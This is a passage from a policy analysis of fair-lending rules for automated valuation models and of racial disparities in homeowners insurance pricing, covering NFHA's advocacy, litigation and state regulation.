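The overall error is (9,000 × 5% + 1,000 × 15%) ÷ 10,000, or 6%. A lender that checks only this number would miss that the error is three times as large for the smaller group. If the developer then offers a new version with errors of 4% for the larger group and 20% for the smaller, the overall error falls to 5.6%. The new version looks better even though it is worse for the group that already had the worse estimates.

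Random testing may not reveal the problem either. A random sample of 200 of these homes would include only about 20 from the smaller group, too few for a reliable estimate. NFHA and NCLC warned that sampling can also repeat errors already in the data.

They also pointed out that the values used to test AVMs may be biased. Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 but a biased appraiser values it at $270,000. If the lender tests AVMs against appraisals, an AVM that gives $270,000 appears to have no error, and one that gives the correct $300,000 appears to be 11% too high. Testing against sale prices avoids the appraiser's bias, but Rice's first objection still applies, since the prices may reflect segregation.

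The final gap is legal, because none of the four factors explicitly bars the use of race or a stand-in for race, or requires anyone to look for a less discriminatory alternative. A company could use a model that meets all four and still lose a disparate impact case at the third step.

The letter's appendix turned these concerns into questions for a lender or developer: whether the AVM gives a 95% confidence band with each estimate, whether there are accuracy gaps for particular groups, and whether anyone has reduced them. These are sensible checks, and the confidence band would be especially useful in neighborhoods with few sales, where a single number can look far more certain than it is.

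### What the agencies accepted and refused

FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models Proposed Rule Meeting* (2023) note of an August 10 call records NFHA's "general acceptance of a principles-based approach" rather than a detailed technical rulebook. In the letter, NFHA and NCLC reasoned that methods for building AVMs and reducing bias were changing quickly. But they called the proposal too open-ended and wanted the rule to name the tests that agencies expected.

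| What NFHA and NCLC wanted | The final rule |
| --- | --- |
| A fifth factor on nondiscrimination | Yes |
| Explicit testing for disparate treatment and disparate impact, with analysis of less discriminatory alternatives | No; companies need controls designed to comply with "applicable nondiscrimination laws" |
| Coverage of AVMs that appraisers use | No |
| Coverage of AVMs that check completed valuations | No |
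| Coverage of servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle loan changes | Partly |
| Coverage of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's tools | Yes for appraisal waivers; no for tools that only review appraisals |
| Coverage of land contracts, in which a buyer pays the seller in installments | Yes |
| New guidance on testing for discrimination | No; the agencies pointed to existing guidance |

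The agencies said they left out appraisers because professional standards already require an appraiser to reach a conclusion that doesn't rely on an AVM, and because lenders would struggle to control the software of the many independent appraisers they deal with. NFHA and NCLC had already objected that a developer could sell the same AVM to an appraiser and a lender, and the rule would cover only the lender's use of it. The lender's controls should catch many of the problems in a shared AVM, so the larger gap is for AVMs that only appraisers use.

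The exclusion for reviews is harder to defend. The agencies reasoned that the original appraisal determines the value and that a later review only checks it. But a lender may use an AVM to decide whether to accept an appraisal. NFHA and NCLC said that a biased AVM could fail to flag a biased appraisal, leaving the low value in place. They were particularly worried about Fannie Mae's Collateral Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Collateral Advisor, which analyze appraisals for risk. The agencies declined to rule on specific products, but the exclusion probably covers both tools when they only review an appraisal.

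Whether the rule applies to a servicer's use of an AVM depends on whose decision it is. If a lender denies a loan modification through a servicer acting on its behalf, the lender must have controls for any AVM involved. A company that only services loans does not itself count as a mortgage originator under the rule. NFHA and NCLC had wanted the rule to cover these decisions no matter who made them, because a valuation during loss mitigation can determine whether a family keeps its home.

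### The industry's objections

Most commenters recognized that AVMs should comply with fair lending law, but several still opposed the fifth factor. The agencies described these objections in the Federal Register without naming the commenters. Some said the factor was unnecessary because discrimination law already applied to AVMs. Two said that documented cases of AVM bias were not common, and one of them warned that regulating a speculative problem could discourage a technology that removes an appraiser's personal bias.

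Small lenders objected that they buy AVMs from vendors and usually can't see the data or the method. One commenter said most community banks lacked both the expertise to test for disparate impact and enough loans to produce a meaningful result. Banks might go back to appraisals, which cost more, and rural borrowers could suffer. Several commenters wanted the agencies to put the burden on vendors instead.

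The agencies answered that lenders already had to obey these laws and remained responsible for what their vendors did, but that a separate factor would make lenders set up specific procedures. They also stressed that a single biased AVM can affect a very large number of homes. On cost, they said each institution could design controls to suit its size and risks, with help from existing guidance.

The agencies' last answer, which appeals to flexibility, is weak because both advocates and industry had asked for clearer instructions. NFHA and NCLC had told the agencies that the existing guidance on appraisals and model risk did not explain how to test an AVM for disparate impact or compare alternatives, and some of the lenders' representatives asked for much the same help.

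NFHA and NCLC suggested that small lenders could comply by asking the vendor for descriptions of the model's variables and test results, and requiring it to certify that the AVM complied with the law. This would be cheaper than having every credit union run its own study. The value of this approach would depend on how well the vendor had tested the model, and the rule sets no minimum test.

### The rule after October 1, 2025

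The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, more than a year after its publication. By then the federal government had changed its position on disparate impact. In an executive order of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is one of the six agencies behind the AVM rule, told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact.

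The fifth factor does not define discrimination. It refers to "applicable" laws, so what a lender must do changes when those laws change. In 2024, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's regulation and the Fair Housing Act both allowed disparate impact claims over an AVM. The CFPB's April 2026 amendment ended such claims under the credit regulation, and fair housing groups are challenging the amendment in court.

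The Fair Housing Act still fills most of that gap. It covers loans secured by homes, as the AVM rule does, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate impact claims under the Act. So on a plain reading, the rule's fifth factor still requires controls for disparate impact. But a bank has less reason to spend money on those controls if its federal examiner no longer asks about disparate impact.

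NFHA's failed request for explicit language looks more important as a result. If the 2024 rule itself had required disparate impact testing, a change to the credit regulation would not have altered that duty, and the agencies would have had to amend the AVM rule to change it.

States could still enforce the rule. The agencies listed state attorneys general among those with a role in enforcing it, and the fourteen who issued civil rights guidance in September 2026 may be more willing to use it. Rice told Congress in July 2024 that the rule "does not create a private right of action", so consumers would have to rely on regulators. One industry commenter had feared that placing part of the rule in the Truth in Lending regulation would invite private suits, but the CFPB responded that its authority came from a different statute.

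A homeowner can still sue under the Fair Housing Act over a discriminatory valuation. But they would need evidence about how the AVM performed on other people's homes, and the rule doesn't require a lender to publish its tests. Bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, so a lender could have poor controls for years before an outsider found out.

The fifth factor, nondiscrimination, also has a weaker legal footing than the other four. Congress required those four, and only Congress can remove them. The agencies added the fifth because they judged it "appropriate", and later officials could propose removing it through an ordinary rulemaking.

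## Insurance scoring and pricing, from the Prudential case to state rules

Mortgage lenders require homeowners insurance for the life of the loan, so a family that can't get a policy usually can't buy the home. NFHA has challenged insurers over access and price since the 1990s. The opposing argument is stronger for insurance than for appraisals, because charging riskier customers more is a normal part of selling insurance.

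### What an insurance score does

An insurance score predicts how likely a customer is to cost the insurer money, for example by filing a claim. Rice told the Senate in January 2024 that the score doesn't normally predict whether the customer will pay the premium. Developers often build it partly from the same credit bureau files that lenders use. They may add the insurer's own records and purchased data on past claims and weather.

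An insurer can use the score to decide whether to offer a policy, what to charge, or both. Suppose an insurer starts with a base premium of $2,000 and multiplies it by 1.1 for the home's location, then by 0.8 for a good score or 1.5 for a poor one. For identical homes, an owner with a good score would pay $1,760 and an owner with a poor score would pay $3,300.

In *Redlined*, a Consumer Federation of America report, Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) cite the federation's 2025 finding that homeowners with lower credit scores pay $1,996, or 99%, more a year on average than those with higher scores.

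Rice's objection to credit data in lending also applies to insurance, since a borrower who defaults on an abusive mortgage can then pay more to insure the same house. Defenders of scoring reply that people under financial stress may be less careful or more inclined to file claims.

### The case against Prudential

NFHA's first insurance settlements dealt with simpler rules. In 1997 HUD announced that Nationwide had agreed to change its eligibility guidelines, after similar settlements with Allstate and State Farm. The three companies insured close to 40% of the homeowners market. Rice (2008) told a House subcommittee in her testimony, *The Impact of Credit-Based Insurance Scoring*, that insurers had limited coverage for old or cheap homes. She said they introduced credit scoring after lawsuits forced several companies to drop those limits.

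The Prudential case involved both kinds of rule. NFHA, four local groups and three Black homeowners from Toledo sued in October 2001, four years after most of the groups had complained to HUD. They alleged that four policies had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic homeowners:

- minimum standards for replacement-cost coverage, based on the home's age, its market value and the gap between that value and the cost of rebuilding;
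- a general refusal since 1994 to sell homeowners policies in Washington, D.C.;
- pricing zones that reflected the racial makeup of neighborhoods;
- the use of credit scores to decide who was eligible.

They also alleged disparate treatment, saying that Prudential put few agents in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods and applied its rules inconsistently there.

Under the market-value rules, a low home price can hurt an owner who isn't selling or borrowing. Robert Scales's house was worth $41,500, and Prudential told him that a market-value policy required a home value of at least $50,000. Monica Holiday-Goodman learned that she could buy neither type of policy if her home's market value was less than half its replacement cost. A house that costs $100,000 to rebuild would meet that rule where it sells for $60,000 but not where it sells for $45,000. Insurers have some reason to worry about such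 homes, since an owner could collect more from a fire than from a sale. None of the three homeowners' accounts involves a credit score.

Judge Sullivan (2002) refused in July of that year to dismiss *National Fair Housing Alliance, Inc. v. Prudential Insurance Co. of America*. He had to assume that the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Prudential had discriminated. He held that the Fair Housing Act covers homeowners insurance and allows disparate impact claims against insurers. Prudential had argued that "[r]isk discrimination is not race discrimination". Sullivan answered that an insurer could defend a policy by showing a business justification, and that the plaintiffs were not contesting its right to assess risk fairly.

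Part of that reasoning is weaker today. Sullivan relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2024, to defer to a 1989 HUD regulation that names property insurance. A judge considering the question afresh would have to decide independently whether the act covers insurance.

During the suit, NFHA asked Indiana's insurance department to block Prudential's sale of its property and casualty business to Liberty Mutual, according to Housing Opportunities Made Equal's *Prudential Insurance Discrimination Lawsuit by HOME Now Involves Liberty Mutual*. The parties settled the case, and Rice gave no terms when she mentioned it to the Senate.

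Rice wrote in her testimony that NFHA's analysis showed Black customers paid more than appropriate risk factors could explain, and that its expert devised a way to get a less discriminatory result than Prudential's model. In 2008 she had given a similar account of an unnamed insurer, probably Prudential, whose scoring model NFHA examined under a protective order.

No court tested these findings. Rice has not said how large the overcharge was, or how well the expert's version predicted losses. The protective order may explain why, but it also prevents outsiders from checking her best example of a fairer insurance model. Her account also concerns prices, while the complaint, as Sullivan summarized it, challenged the use of credit scores to decide eligibility.

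### One price gap under two legal standards

State insurance law bans unfair discrimination, which means charging different prices for the same risk. Insurers may generally use a factor that predicts losses unless the state specifically prohibits it, as states commonly do with race. The factor doesn't have to cause the losses. Rice told the House in 2008 that the actuarial standard on risk classification accepts a statistical relationship.

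Under disparate impact law, it also matters whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the insurer's purpose. A hypothetical insurer is choosing between two models. A fifth of its customers are Black, the rest are white, and the average premium is $2,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in losses explained | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Average premium, Black customers | $2,160 | $2,048 |
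| Average premium, white customers | $1,960 | $1,988 |
| Gap | $200 | $60 |

State law allows the insurer to use Model A because its variables predict losses. In a disparate impact case, a challenger could accept that Model A is predictive and still win by pointing to Model B.

Switching to Model B would save the average Black customer $112 and cost the average white customer $28. Insurers call this a cross-subsidy, in which low-risk customers pay for the losses of others, but the term fits only if Model A's prices match the two groups' losses better than Model B's do. If Black customers' claims cost $60 more on average, Model A was overcharging them. If the difference is $200, Model B would undercharge them, and white customers would make up the shortfall.

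To settle this, the insurer would have to compare premiums with claims for each group, because the two models' nearly equal overall accuracy isn't enough. That comparison is difficult because insurers usually don't record customers' race.

### The insurers' defense

Insurers also argue that they can't ignore a useful predictor while competitors use it. An insurer that charges everyone the same will lose low-risk customers to a rival that charges them less, and will then have to raise prices for those who remain. A rule barring all insurers from using the predictor would reduce that problem, though low-risk customers would still pay more than if insurers used it.

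The best evidence for the insurers is a 2007 study of car insurance by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which concluded that credit-based scores predict claims. Rice, however, told the House that the study had found "scant evidence" of a meaningful link between the scores and losses. The FTC found some proxy effect for race in three of four types of coverage but said, in a passage Rice herself quoted, that this was "not the primary source" of the scores' relationship with risk.

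She also said that the FTC had not tried to build a less discriminatory model, but its report describes an attempt in which researchers could not find a model that narrowed racial differences and still predicted claims well. Such a model may still exist, particularly for homeowners insurance, and Rice objected that insurers had handpicked the data. But unlike NFHA's work on Prudential, the FTC's attempt is public.

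Rice is more persuasive when she argues that a factor's ability to predict losses does not by itself justify using it to set prices. She cited an analysis of 100,000 North American drivers in which crash records varied with zodiac sign. Some of that variation may be chance, and the evidence that credit predicts losses is much stronger. But few people would accept higher premiums for Libras even if the pattern proved real. Lawmakers already make this kind of judgment when they prohibit pricing by race whether or not race predicts losses.

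In 2008 Rice wanted Congress to ban the use of credit information in personal insurance, or at least freeze it during the mortgage crisis. She backed one bill to ban it and criticized another that would have let the FTC decide whether scoring was discriminatory and given consumers no right to sue. In her 2024 testimony on insurance, she put more emphasis on finding fairer models. A ban is easier to enforce, but insurers might replace credit data with other variables that correlate with race.

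The insurers' main legal defense is the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which lets state insurance law prevail over general federal laws that would impair it. Sullivan called a version of this argument "regularly rejected" in 2002, but it has since had more success. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that Texas law allows insurers to use credit scores that have a racially disparate impact, as long as they don't intend to discriminate. A federal claim against the same practice would then conflict with state law. Rosenbluth (2017), in *Fair Housing Act Challenges to the Use of Consumer Credit Information*, examined whether the 1945 act bars such claims against homeowners insurers. The answer may depend on the homeowner's state.

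### HUD's rule and the suit against State Farm

Insurance trade groups sued in Washington and Chicago in 2013, after HUD issued a rule on disparate impact and declined to exempt insurers. They argued that the rule would disrupt risk-based pricing and intrude on state regulation. In 2014 the Chicago court ordered HUD to give a better answer to the insurers' objections. HUD did so in 2016 but still refused a blanket exemption, saying courts could consider the McCarran-Ferguson Act case by case. HUD won the Washington case in the trial court in September 2023 and the Chicago case in March 2024.

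HUD has since proposed to eliminate the rule, according to NAR's *The Washington Report* (2026), so those victories may soon matter little. The repeal may not have been final on September 17, when NFHA wrote that the administration "moves to eliminate" a 50-year-old civil rights standard. Repeal would leave the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in place. But in that decision, the Court also told judges to dismiss claims that don't tie the disparity to a particular policy. NFHA faced that requirement in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Travelers Indemnity Company* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over an insurer's neutral policy.

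*Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Chicago in December 2022, challenges claims handling under disparate impact law. The plaintiffs allege that State Farm's automated fraud detection tools subject Black homeowners to more paperwork and longer delays. They rely on a survey of about 800 policyholders, which can show differences in experience but not how the software produced them. In September 2023 the judge dismissed some claims and let a disparate impact claim continue. Like the Prudential decision, this one settled only whether the allegations were plausible. To prove their case, the plaintiffs will probably need State Farm's internal records.

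### What states require of insurers' models

States can demand those records without waiting for a lawsuit, but they differ in what they ask insurers to test.

| State measure | Application to homeowners insurance | Testing by race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York guidance, July 2024 | Underwriting and pricing | Expected, including a search for less discriminatory alternatives |
| Colorado law of 2021 and its rules | Covered by the law, but not by the governance rule as extended in 2025 | The law bans unjustified racial disparities; the governance rule sets no single statistical test |
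| State regulators' model bulletin, December 2023 | Applies where a state adopts it | No specific requirement; insurers need a written AI governance program |

New York's guidance, which Rice has cited, is the closest to disparate impact law because it has insurers follow much the same steps. An insurer without direct data on customers' race may estimate it with accepted statistical methods. But the guidance is a regulator's letter explaining existing law, so it is easier to withdraw than a statute.

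Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination falls between the two legal standards. A disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group is unfair if it exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses. For the hypothetical insurer, the main question would be whether losses justified the $200 gap, and the existence of Model B would matter less. Colorado's governance rule first applied to life insurers, in 2023. A later draft rule would have required them to estimate customers' race and test outcomes. The state extended the governance rule to auto and health insurers in October 2025.

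About half the states had adopted the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin by mid-2025. The bulletin directs insurers to document and oversee their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors. An insurer could follow it without ever learning whether Black customers pay more for the same risk, which falls short of what NFHA asked for in its July 2026 principles.

The September 2026 guidance from fourteen state attorneys general does not list insurance as a separate subject.

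Ordinary state insurance law can also apply to discrimination that doesn't involve models. According to Cornelissen and colleagues, Maryland's insurance regulator found in 2025 that Erie Insurance had used undisclosed agent incentives to discourage sales in predominantly Black communities, especially in Baltimore. NFHA had made somewhat similar allegations about Prudential's sales practices more than 20 years earlier.

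### The premium gap between neighborhoods

The Consumer Federation's July 2026 study is the most detailed recent evidence on how location affects home insurance prices. Cornelissen and colleagues bought 216,151 test quotes covering 32,978 ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, with an average credit score and a 20-year-old home that would cost $350,000 to replace. The researchers classified each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group.

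The average premium was $3,184 in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. The gaps changed as the researchers added controls:

| Controls | Black ZIP codes | Hispanic ZIP codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +16% | +30% |
| State | +12% | +9% |
| State and environmental risk | +15% | +14% |
| All of these, plus housing age and density, and claim frequency and cost | +10% | +11% |

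Much of the Hispanic gap exists because Hispanic neighborhoods are concentrated in states where insurance is expensive, such as Florida and Texas. The remaining gaps are $318 a year for Black neighborhoods and $350 for Hispanic ones.

Insurers argue that older and denser neighborhoods are riskier, partly because fire spreads more easily there, and that prices reflect actual losses. The study's results partly support them, since accounting for those factors narrowed both gaps. The results also vary too much by state to show a single national pattern. Before controls for neighborhood risk, premiums in Black ZIP codes were 74% higher than in white ones in Michigan but 32% lower in North Carolina.

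The remaining 10% or 11% could reflect discrimination, or risks that the controls miss. For example, past claims may understate the risk of a rare disaster, and federal estimates of environmental losses may differ from the insurers' own. The researchers say only that the gaps raise the possibility of racial bias. They compared quotes, rather than policies people bought, across neighborhoods, so they can't show whether a Black and a white homeowner on the same street pay different prices.

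The study also can't measure the effect of insurance scores, because every imaginary customer had the same credit. The federation's 99% figure compares people with lower and higher credit scores, not racial groups. Cornelissen and colleagues expect the full racial gap to be larger because Black and Hispanic homeowners have lower credit scores on average. That is plausible, but adding the two results together wouldn't give the full gap. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, reports in a review of other research that people with lower scores and people in neighborhoods of color often pay more even when their disaster risk is comparable.

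The federation wants states to prohibit pricing by ZIP code or any smaller area. Suppose expected losses are $1,000 per home in one ZIP code and $3,000 in another with the same number of homes. An insurer that combined them into one territory would charge $2,000 per home, before expenses and profit. That would help owners in the second ZIP code, whatever caused their higher losses, but owners in the first would pay $1,000 more than their expected losses. Requiring insurers to test for disparate impact would be more precise, because it could target the part of a price gap that risk does not explain.

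NFHA includes property insurance in the AI chapter of its 2026 Trends Report, whose title describes 2025 as a year of "Institutional Adoption and Deregulation". For the first time since the series began in 1996, HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their data, so the report's complaint totals leave out HUD's cases. NFHA got the Justice Department's figures from the department's public website.

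Public data on insurance prices are even scarcer. Cornelissen and colleagues propose that insurers publish individual transactions every year, as mortgage lenders already do. To include race, as lenders' data do, insurers would have to start asking applicants for it or estimate it. The District of Columbia's insurance department estimated race from drivers' names and addresses in its study of car insurance.
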